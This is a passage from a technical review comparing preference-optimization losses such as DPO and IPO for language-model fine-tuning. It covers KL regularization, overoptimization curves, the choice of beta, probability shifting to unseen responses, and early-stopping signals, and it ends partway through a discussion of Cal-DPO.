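*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme version of the problem for both DPO and IPO. If the reference policy gives some response zero probability, a policy can fit the preferences in the dataset well and still give that response positive probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so their KL stays finite but can become large.

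Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using one epoch of DPO either alone or with an added KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model.

| Model | Training | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO with KL penalty | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO with KL penalty | 49.0 | 50.5% |

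The reductions in KL are many times larger than the variation across the three random seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points. Since the penalty on fresh samples reduced KL so much, DPO's own regularization had evidently not prevented much of the model's movement from its starting point. The experiment did not include IPO, but its squared loss uses the same fixed responses and also lacks a penalty on fresh samples.

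### Comparing the losses with a gold preference model

To test whether the choice of f affects quality, Tang and colleagues adapted the gold-reward design from research on reward models. They trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the summarization dataset and used it to relabel all the training pairs. They then trained smaller models on the new labels with each of the six losses. The paper gives the size of these smaller models as 110 million parameters where it describes this experiment and 700 million elsewhere.

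For each loss, the researchers swept β over several orders of magnitude, including values as low as 0.01 and as high as 100, and used constant learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Each run lasted 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, the gold model compared the trained model's summaries with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model. The comparison measured the quality of new summaries for 256 prompts from the training set.

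Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The squared loss led to overoptimization like the others, despite its finite target. The same gold model provided the training labels and the win-rate judgments, so the decline cannot come from a difference between the preferences used for training and evaluation. Peak win rates were similar across losses and occurred at a similar KL, so the curves provide no evidence that a finite target produces a better model at the same distance from the reference policy.

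These curves pool checkpoints from all values of β and all stages of training. They show what a developer could achieve by using the gold model to choose β and the stopping point. A developer without the gold model would also want a loss that keeps the model's performance near its peak for a long time during training, which pooled curves cannot show.

The best β differed between losses. Tang and colleagues used the 90th percentile of win rates at each β to estimate the best achievable result. By this measure, the squared and truncated squared losses peaked near β = 1 and most of the others near 10. The optimum for the logistic loss is uncertain, because a separate breakdown of its runs puts the best overall performance near β = 1. A tenfold difference would be larger than the factor of two that the Taylor expansion predicts. Nearly unanimous labels could explain part of the discrepancy, and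 the optima are only rough estimates.

Differences in KL also depended on β. At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses kept the model closest to its starting point. It moved further under the hinge loss, and furthest under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. The Taylor ratio doesn't predict this order well. The exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss but behaved like the logistic loss, and the hinge loss has a ratio of zero but came in the middle. The slope at large margins fits the results better, since the model moved furthest under the three losses that never stop widening the margin.

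At small β, the losses hardly differed in KL because both are nearly linear in the margin. At β = 0.01 and a margin of 10 nats, βρ is only 0.1, and the linear term of the expansion is 20 times the size of the squared term for IPO and 40 times for DPO. An optimizer that cancels the losses' overall scale therefore makes nearly the same updates under either. IPO's target is 100 nats at this β, too far away to restrain the model. The similarity in KL seems at odds with Rafailov and colleagues' sweep over Pythia models, in which IPO did better under weak regularization.

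Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the dataset's original human labels. A prompted PaLM-2 model compared summaries from each trained model with those from the supervised fine-tuned model on 2,000 examples. All the losses reached similar peak win rates at β between about 0.1 and 1, and win rates dropped sharply when β became too large. The losses also performed about equally when the researchers compared them directly with one another at β = 0.1. This is unsurprising, because the losses had also differed little at small β in the gold-model experiment. Still, the similar peaks across the sweep support the view that choosing β well matters more than choosing f.

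### Curvature and stability over a long run

Agarwal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the squared loss to have an advantage. Where a loss is nearly flat, a model can get very close to the lowest possible loss with margins far from the best ones. At β = 0.1, raising a margin from 70 to 100 nats lowers the DPO loss by less than 0.001. The squared loss has the same curvature (the rate at which its slope changes) everywhere, so an error of 30 nats always raises the loss substantially.

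Their theorem compares the trained policy π with a benchmark policy π*, whose margin minimizes the expected loss separately for every pair of possible responses. It assumes that the model can represent this benchmark and that all margins lie between −R and R. The loss must also be proper, which means that its best margin is determined by the true preference probability. A coverage condition requires the reward error on the benchmark's own responses to be at most C times the error on the dataset's responses. Finally, the loss must have a curvature of at least c around the optimum. If the trained policy's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by ε, then, up to constant factors,

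E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(Cε/c) + e^R · Cε/c

For the squared loss, c is a constant, while for the logistic loss it shrinks exponentially as R grows. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) traces a similar exponential factor in online RLHF to the same flatness. When one response is far better than the other, the preference probability is close to 1, and a small error in that probability can correspond to a large error in reward.

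The bound does not show which loss gives better answers, because each loss has its own benchmark. The logistic benchmark recovers the true reward if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The squared-loss benchmark does so if preference probabilities rise linearly with the reward difference, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic. A squared loss might therefore bring the model closer to a worse benchmark. An appendix relaxes the requirement that the model represent the benchmark exactly, but this adds an error term.

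Comparing curvatures is also not enough, because the bound depends on ε/c and the two losses have different values of ε. Both bounds also include the factor e^R. The theorem requires every log-probability to be at most R/4 in size, so a summary with a log-probability of −40 nats implies R ≥ 160. With a factor of at least e^160, the bound is too loose to estimate the actual KL divergence under either loss, and it is better read as an argument about the direction of the effect.

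The accompanying experiment used a T5 model with 770 million parameters and the Reddit summarization dataset with human labels. Agarwal and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps with batches of 32 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, reached after a 2,000-step warm-up. They added a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 and tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss showed no significant difference across the three values, and the paper reports results for that loss at 0.5. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the starting model.

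Performance improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Under the logistic loss (DPO), it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss (IPO) it stayed near its peak for the rest of the run. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell under both losses, steeply for DPO and mildly for IPO. By the last batch, the average size of the margin was 73 nats for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The paper lists the corresponding curvatures, measured with respect to βρ, as 0.00066 and 2.0. With respect to ρ, as in the theorem, they would be about 0.0000066 and 0.5, which is a larger ratio.

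The researchers also trained versions that left the reference policy out of the margin. With the squared loss, including the reference policy gave consistently better summaries. With the logistic loss, the version without it was slightly better early on but clearly worse after about 5,000 steps, by which time both versions had collapsed.

A margin of 73 nats is far beyond the 3 to 5 nats that Jiang and colleagues measured on held-out pairs after one epoch of DPO. Long training at a high learning rate can evidently push a language model's margins far enough for the logistic loss's lack of a finite target to matter. But the difference between the two losses is partly a difference in regularization. Multiplying β by the Taylor ratio gives 0.05 for the logistic run and 0.5 for the squared run, so the squared run's relative penalty was ten times as strong. The squared loss did perform about as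 well at β = 0.1, where its target is 10 nats, which suggests that it is less sensitive to β. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. They described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", so any run that produced longer summaries would have lost votes for that reason alone.

The logistic loss does not inevitably cause the collapse. The collapse began as the learning rate reached its full value, which was three to ten times the rates Tang and colleagues used. In their sweep, logistic runs at β = 100 stayed so close to the starting model for 20,000 steps that they had trouble reaching the best win rate. Agarwal and colleagues did not test β above 1, so their experiment does not show whether a more strongly regularized logistic run would have been as stable as the squared-loss run.

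## Win rates when regularization is weak

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with several losses over a range of β values, with smaller values giving weaker regularization. At the same β, IPO's win rates declined less than DPO's, and they hardly declined at all for the largest models. But the IPO models also stayed closer to the reference policy. Studies that compare the losses at the same KL divergence, or that tune β separately for each loss, have found no clear difference in quality.

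### Three losses and three model sizes

The experiment compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss stops widening the margin once βρ reaches 1. For each loss, the researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, for 63 runs in total. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, each model trained for one epoch on 92,000 human-labeled preference pairs. The researchers evaluated the final model and four evenly spaced checkpoints from each run. Each one summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. The two summaries appeared in random order because such judges can favor a position.

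Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended with a lower KL at the same β, and its win rate was less prone to decline. The 1B models reached much higher KL than the larger models under the same settings, and their win rates were lower and began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B models' win rates declined less, with little or no decline under IPO.

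A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small gaps between individual runs are weak evidence of a real difference. The hump is better supported because it recurs across losses and model sizes. The finding about IPO at 6.9B is less certain than the hump because it comes from only seven runs.

Rafailov and colleagues also used DPO and SLiC to train Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, and again found overoptimization. This extends the result to another model and dataset, but not to IPO.

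Even large models can fail when regularization is weak. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B with DPO on several sets of preferences. At β = 0.05, one of the models ended its answers by counting upward or repeating itself, which required raising β to 0.2. The learning rate was 40 times that of Rafailov and colleagues, which may have contributed to the collapse.

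### How early the win rate peaks

In weakly regularized runs, the 6.9B models usually had their best win rate after a quarter of the epoch. The win rate then fell while KL kept rising. With batches of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and the first 150 were learning-rate warmup, so the win rate peaked soon after warmup ended. The checkpoints were widely spaced, so this timing is approximate and the peak may have come earlier. The smaller models followed a similar pattern under all three losses.

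In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found similar timing in a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants they tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. A developer who runs a full epoch by default may therefore train well past the best checkpoint.

### A formula for the rise and fall

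Rafailov and colleagues described the hump with a formula from the earlier research on reward models:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Since R is zero at d = 0, it makes sense to read it as the gain in win rate over the starting model. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero at

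d = exp(a/b − 1)

This point is a maximum because the second derivative, −b/d, is negative everywhere. The gain at the peak is b times the value of d there. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the distance is e times its value at the peak and the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

For example, if a = 10 and b = 4, with gains in percentage points, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, which corresponds to a KL of about 20 nats.

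| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 17.9 |
| 80 | 11.1 |
| 148 | 0 |

In this example, a quarter of the KL at which the gain peaks gives 85% of the peak gain, so stopping somewhat too early loses little of the gain, and less than overshooting by the same factor.

The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support using √KL more clearly than they support the logarithm. The choice between the formula and the quadratic in d matters mostly outside the measured range. A quadratic in d that starts at zero returns to zero at 4 times the KL at which it peaks, whereas the formula does so at 7.4 times.

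The peak's position should also depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons, so KL beyond about log M nats brings no further gain. They tested how the gain depends on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variance.

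For 92,000 pairs, log M is 11.4 nats, and ten times as many pairs would add only 2.3. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because they leave out constants and the experiments used separate reward models instead of DPO or IPO. Even so, the 45 to 69 nats that Song and colleagues measured after one epoch of DPO may well be more than is useful with a dataset of this size.

### Loss and accuracy as warning signs

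Running a judge on every checkpoint is expensive, so developers would prefer to detect the decline from the loss or from the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs. Rafailov and colleagues computed both measures on held-out data, but neither predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Checking the held-out loss, the usual test for overfitting, can therefore miss overoptimization.

The hump partly explains the lack of correlation. A measure that improves steadily during training does so both while the win rate rises and while it falls, so its overall correlation with the win rate can be near zero even if it tracks the model's progress perfectly. The loss also depends directly on β. A margin of 10 nats gives a DPO loss of 0.64 at β = 0.01 and 0.31 at β = 0.1, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model has learned more. Comparing checkpoints within a single run avoids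 the problem with β but not the one with the hump. Choosing checkpoints by validation loss is nevertheless common, and *Cultivating Pluralism* does so.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a reason why a model that ranks pairs well might still write poor answers. In their analysis, the value of each next token includes an estimate of how good the rest of the response can be. This estimate is a soft maximum over possible continuations, most of which never occur in the training data. If two continuations are equally likely under the reference policy and have estimated values of 1 and 0, the soft maximum is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore gives the highest estimate more influence, even when that estimate is wrong. This argument does not depend on whether the loss is logistic or squared.

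### Comparing the losses at the same β

The formulas predict IPO's lower KL at the same β, because the slope of its loss shrinks faster than DPO's as the margin grows. At β = 0.05, the target margin in Rafailov and colleagues' version of IPO is 20 nats. At a margin of 10 nats, IPO's slope is 50% of its initial size and DPO's is 76%.

The predicted difference between the losses shrinks as β falls, and in the generalized-loss experiment KL hardly differed between them at small β. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless found that IPO degraded less in weakly regularized runs. The difference in setup could matter, since the generalized-loss experiment tracked the median KL of T5 models over 20,000 steps, while Rafailov and colleagues measured Pythia models during a single epoch of about 720 steps.

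Even for a single loss, β is an imperfect measure of regularization. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β also multiplies the gradient and so affects how fast the model learns. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope βσ(−βρ) has fallen to some tolerance t. The final margin is then

ρ = log(β/t − 1)/β

If β is below 2t, the slope is too small from the start and the model doesn't move. The margin is largest near β = 4.6t, which matches the paper's peak, and shrinks again for larger β. With t = 0.01, the final margin is 0 at β = 0.02, 28 nats at β = 0.046 and 8 nats at β = 0.5. The paper proposes a modified loss with the same optimum whose update size does not depend directly on β. Optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale the gradient, which should weaken the effect. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, and in their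 runs KL was larger when β was smaller, consistent with the usual account.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure toward the preferences, the reverse of the usual reading. The paper's reading would be correct below the peak. It also reports that two DPO training paths ending at the same β produced measurably different models. Equal β values therefore do not guarantee equal regularization, even with the same loss.

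IPO does decline when its regularization is weak enough. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with DPO and IPO at several values of β. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Under both losses, the average rating fell once KL became large. DPO balanced quality and KL best at β = 0.05, and the researchers used β = 0.01 for IPO. They write IPO in its original form, so β = 0.01 sets a target of 50 nats and corresponds to 0.02 in Rafailov and colleagues' version.

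### Comparing the losses at the same KL divergence

A lower KL counts in favor of the squared loss itself only if DPO models at the same KL write worse answers. The generalized-loss experiment tested this and found that all six losses reached similar peak win rates at a similar KL. Rafailov and colleagues' results are compatible with that finding. If all losses share one curve of win rate against KL, an IPO run that stays at low KL will show little decline because it never reaches the range where models get worse. Calling IPO less prone to overoptimization leaves open whether it writes better answers at a given KL or only stays at a lower KL.

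The experiments also used different judges. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human labels and evaluated with GPT-4, so some of their decline could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the human labelers. The generalized-loss experiment used one gold model for both labeling and evaluation, and its win rates still rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing methods by KL probably matters less here, since both losses train on the same pairs by gradient descent.

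In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each loss separately. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries for one epoch, trying at least six values of β and several learning rates per loss. GPT-4o then compared 500 summaries from each tuned model with reference summaries. DPO won 91.2% of the comparisons and IPO 91.4%, up from 35.6% for the supervised fine-tuned model. The standard error of each result is more than a point, so the difference between DPO and IPO is within the margin of error. Six other losses scored between 87.2% and 92.6%, and the task may be too easy to separate good methods. The researchers also plotted quality against KL for an 8B model on an instruction-following benchmark, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

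On the summarization task, the best β was 0.05 for DPO and 0.005 for IPO, which gives IPO a target margin of 100 nats. Jiang and colleagues measured average held-out margins of only 3 to 5 nats after an epoch of DPO at β = 0.1. Margins can grow larger at smaller β, but few pairs probably reached 100 nats in one epoch. The best IPO run therefore likely behaved much like a loss without a finite target. The search also included targets of 5 and 10 nats, but neither was best. Across the paper's six combinations of model and dataset, the best IPO target ranged from 10 to 500 nats.

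| Experiment | Models | Judge | IPO targets tested | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 1B to 6.9B | GPT-4 Turbo | 1/β, for seven values of β | Losses at the same β |
| Generalized losses, gold-model test | T5, 110M or 700M | 11B preference model, which also labeled the pairs | 0.01 to 100 nats | Losses at the same β and at the same KL |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, *Learn Your Reference Model* | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4 ratings | 5 to 167 nats | Quality against KL within each loss |
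| Gorbatovski and colleagues, *Differences* | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o | 5 to 714 nats | Each loss at its best settings |

A developer who switches from DPO to IPO without changing β will therefore probably get a model that stays closer to its starting point. Raising β under DPO should have a similar effect. The largest IPO models in these papers have 14 billion parameters, so the comparison remains untested at the scale of Llama 3.3 70B, where weakly regularized DPO collapsed.

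### Corrections that work at equal KL

If the shape of the loss matters little at a given KL, a remedy has to change something else. Nguyen and colleagues changed which responses the regularization covers, so that it acts more like a KL penalty. Sampling new responses from the model throughout training would achieve this but is expensive. Importance sampling instead reweights the existing pairs, multiplying the loss on each pair by

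w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

A pair that the current model would produce twice as often as the reference policy gets a weight of two. If the pairs came from the reference policy, the weighted average matches, in expectation, the average over new pairs from the current model. Probability ratios for whole responses can be very large, so the researchers cap the weight. Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but it should take the smaller to cap the weight.

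The weights also slow training. If both responses in a pair lose 3 nats of log-probability, the weight falls to e^(−6), or 0.0025, and the pair has almost no further influence. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping.

The experiments trained models on Reddit summaries for two epochs, with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. An 8B gold reward model labeled the pairs and judged the results. At β = 0.01, the win rates of plain DPO and most of its regularized variants rose and then declined. The weighted version settled at a KL of about 30 nats, and its win rate did not decline. At β = 0.1, it reached a higher KL than the other methods and still won more often, so it does more than strengthen the penalty. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. The method can also be applied to IPO, but the reported experiments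 compare only versions of DPO.

Part of the paper's explanation for the improvement is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues split the gradient of the unweighted penalty into two terms and argue that one pushes down the probability of the dataset's responses. But the other term pushes it back up. When the log-probabilities of all these responses have fallen by the same amount, the two terms cancel exactly, so the unweighted penalty neither causes nor resists such a fall.

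In *Learn Your Reference Model*, Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference policy during training. One version blends the current model's parameters into the reference at every step, and the other periodically replaces the reference with the current model, for example every 512 steps. At high KL from the original model, both DPO and IPO received better ratings with these updates than without them. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead adjusts β for each pair. It also reports better results than plain DPO, but its comparison of quality and KL does not include IPO.

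The benefit of updating the reference policy depends on how it is updated. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 6.9B, IPO with periodic replacement of the reference won 52.5% of comparisons with plain IPO and lost 38.2%. With continuous blending of the reference, it won 39.2% and lost 48.2%. DPO showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

Replacing the reference policy also loosens IPO's bound on the margin. Each replacement resets ρ to zero on every pair, and the target then applies relative to the new reference policy. With a target of 50 nats, a pair could gain another 50 after each replacement. IPO therefore produced better answers at high KL without a fixed limit on the total margin, so such a limit is probably not needed to prevent the decline.

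## Falling probabilities and weight on unseen responses

A finite target sets the difference between two log-ratios but not the value of either. A model can therefore meet IPO's target exactly while both responses in a pair become unlikely and probability moves to responses that appear nowhere in the data. In experiments on language models, wide gaps between preferred and rejected responses were associated with worse answers under both IPO and DPO. Adding a term that anchors each response's probability helped in several experiments, but few of these used a squared loss.

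### Two policies with the same margin

Suppose the dataset contains one pair for a prompt, in which annotators preferred response A to response B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 5%. At τ = 0.1, IPO's target is 5 nats. The table compares two policies that meet this target. One keeps the pair's total probability at 10%, and the other moves nearly all of it to C, a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy.

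| | Reference policy | Probability stays on the pair | Probability moves to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (preferred) | 5% | 9.93% | 0.05% |
| Response B (rejected) | 5% | 0.067% | 0.00034% |
| Response C (not in the data) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 9.95% |
| All other responses | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Margin ρ (nats) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.07 | 1.1 |

Both policies have an IPO loss of zero. They also have the same DPO loss, since both losses depend only on ρ. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) notes more generally that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged.

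The loss permits the bad policy, but training does not necessarily produce it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for every response, gradient descent would raise A's score and lower B's by 2.5 each. After renormalizing, A would have a probability of 40%, and the total probability of responses outside the pair would fall from 90% to 59%. If the rejected response starts out much more common, with reference probabilities of 1% for A and 50% for B, the same update would instead raise the total for responses outside the pair from 49% to 75%. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related effect in DPO, in which probability can shift to outputs that were already likely before training.

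In a real language model, an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar texts. A summary with a log-probability of −40 nats has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so suppressing it alone frees almost no probability for other responses. The model's behavior changes only if the probabilities of many similar answers also fall.

### Why the preference data allow many solutions

Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to describe the problem. They put the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for every possible prompt and response into one vector v. Each preference pair corresponds to a row q with +1 in the preferred response's position, −1 in the rejected response's position and zeros elsewhere, so the pair's margin is q · v. Stacking the rows gives a matrix Q, and the loss depends on v only through Qv.

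Adding any vector u with Qu = 0 to v leaves every margin unchanged. These vectors form the null space of Q, which is very large because a dataset of 92,000 pairs gives at most 92,000 independent rows, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. One such vector lowers the log-ratios of A and B by the same amount. Since probabilities must sum to one, other responses gain the probability that A and B lose, and the training loss does not limit the probability of a response that appears in no pair.

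Rafailov and colleagues' smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one for y1 over y2 and one for y2 over y1. If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the DPO loss is smallest when the trained policy does too. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this minimum, and (0, 0, 1), which puts all the probability on the unseen y3, achieves it in the limit. IPO has the same set of solutions, because its two targets have opposite signs and average to zero. Rafailov and colleagues present conflicting labels as a way to satisfy the condition of their theorem, but lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same factor satisfies it for any pair. The conflict gives DPO a finite optimum. IPO has one even without conflict, so a single unanimous pair is enough to give it infinitely many solutions.

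Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, describe this problem in an appendix. Their example has three actions, a uniform reference policy, and data that compare only y1 and y2. The loss fixes only the ratio of those two actions' probabilities. If y1 always wins and τ = 0.1, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148, and y3 can have any probability from zero to almost one. The policy that IPO is supposed to find is only one of these solutions.

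The main theorem guarantees a unique solution only if the distribution behind the data covers every response the reference policy can produce. A language model gives every string some probability, so no finite dataset meets this condition. Even if a finite dataset covered every response, its comparisons would also have to link them. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, the data don't determine how probability is divided between the two pairs. Many preference datasets have just one pair per prompt, so they determine only the ratio between those two responses' probabilities. Everything else about the probabilities depends on the starting point, the optimizer and how the model generalizes.

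### What small networks do

To see which solutions a neural network reaches, Rafailov and colleagues built a decision tree small enough that they could compute the probability of every sequence. The policy, a recurrent neural network, starts from a single state and makes three choices in a row, much as a language model chooses one token after another. Each choice is among three actions, so there are 27 possible sequences. They first fine-tuned the network on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them.

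DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference pair, often concentrating it on a few of them. The probability of the two sequences in the pair could shrink considerably. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although IPO's target in this formulation drops from 100 nats to 2 over that range. A close target therefore didn't prevent the shift. Results varied a lot between runs, and in one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Such variation is expected if the loss has many equally good solutions. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen under all three losses but not how severe it is in a language model.

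Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, tracked how response probabilities changed over time in another small network, with four prompts and ten responses. Eight responses appeared in the preference data and began with a probability of 12% each. Under DPO, the preferred responses rose in probability and later fell, while the two unseen responses rose.

Yan and colleagues explain this partly by an imbalance in the gradient. In magnitude, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability. This factor grows without limit as the rejected response becomes rare. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar argument from the curvature of the logarithm. But the imbalance depends on the choice of variable, since the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities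 are equal and opposite. The factor is also the same for any loss that depends only on ρ, so it would apply to IPO at every margin except the target, where both derivatives are zero.

A more convincing part of the explanation is that the two responses in a pair often share words and patterns, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports such spillover after single DPO updates. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one became more likely along with it, while unrelated responses barely changed. The paper suggests that preferred responses may lose probability this way if they resemble responses that other updates suppress.

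None of these mechanisms requires a logistic loss. A finite target can still indirectly limit the fall in log-probabilities, because a pair that has reached its target contributes no gradient to the shared parameters. This may partly explain why log-probabilities fell less under IPO in Agarwal and colleagues' long run, where IPO also had the stronger regularization.

### Larger gaps and worse answers in language models

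Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether preferred responses need to stay likely for a model to improve. They trained two instruction-tuned models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The two datasets were a version of UltraFeedback with 62,600 training pairs and a proprietary collection of more than 100,000 examples that included multilingual conversations and code. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an added regularization term, tried six settings for each, and trained for at most one epoch.

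The trained models answered 433 prompts, and a proprietary reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer to the same prompt. The researchers converted the difference between the two scores into a win probability, σ(r_model − r_competitor). The main competitor was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and comparisons with four other models gave similar results.

Models that assigned higher likelihood to preferred responses did not consistently have a higher win probability. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model. The best models were in the middle of the range, rather than at the extreme where preferred responses are most likely and rejected ones least likely. Under both DPO and IPO, win probability fell in runs with very large gaps between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses,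 especially after 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback.

Shi and colleagues measured the gap as the difference in average log-probability per token on validation pairs, without subtracting the reference policy's values. IPO's target applies to ρ on the training pairs, and ρ uses whole-response totals relative to the reference policy. The results therefore don't show whether the declining IPO runs had reached their targets, which are large when τ is small. The correlation between a wider gap and worse answers may also not be causal, since longer training and weaker regularization both widen the gap and either could harm the answers in some other way.

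### Two warning signs

Shi and colleagues found two signs of decline that can be measured without a judge, both in the model's distribution over the next token. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one token has most of the probability.

Suppose only two tokens matter at some position, and the token from the preferred response has a probability of 90%. The entropy is 0.47 bits. If training lowers that probability to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the model's answers become more varied. At 10%, the entropy is back to 0.47 bits, but the other token now dominates. A fall in entropy after a rise can therefore mean that the model has begun to favor tokens that the preferred responses do not contain. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and the fall often began when win probability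 peaked.

The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but this total shrank as probability spread over the rest of the vocabulary. This made the model more likely to pick an odd token, such as a word from another language. Shi and colleagues sampled from the smallest set of tokens that held 75% of the probability, so a token outside the top ten could appear only where the top ten held less than 75%.

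These signs could be more useful than held-out loss and ranking accuracy, which did not predict win rates in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Entropy has its own turning point, so a developer can look for a reversal without knowing in advance what value is too low. Shi and colleagues propose using entropy as a signal for early stopping, but the evidence consists of matching turning points in learning curves. A test of the rule on new runs would be stronger evidence.

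### Why some decline is expected

A falling likelihood is not necessarily a fault. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before preference training, so these responses resemble samples from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio on them is then approximately

E[log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. It is zero at the start of training and positive as soon as the models differ, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses has to fall if the model changes at all. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this quantity and found that they rose and then fell, as they did with the usual KL divergence, under all three losses. Win rates therefore improved while the log-probability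 fell a little and worsened as it fell further.

Shi and colleagues likewise found that models with a slightly lower likelihood of producing the preferred responses gave more varied answers and, early in training, had a higher win probability. But models that kept the preferred responses more likely did better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The best likelihood may therefore depend on whether a developer cares more about open-ended conversation or factual recall.

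### Anchoring each response

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add a separate target for each response. Let u and v be the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, so that ρ = u − v. Cal-DPO combines a logistic loss on ρ with two squared terms, which pull u towards 1/(2β) and v towards −1/(2β). Rearranging these terms shows what they add to IPO:

(u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))² = ½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(u + v)²

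The first term on the right is an IPO loss with a target of 1/β. The second penalizes shifting both log-ratios in the same direction, which IPO does not penalize. With a target of 5 nats, the first term is still zero for both policies in the opening example. The second term is 6.6 for the policy that keeps its probability on the pair and 101 for the policy that moves it to C.

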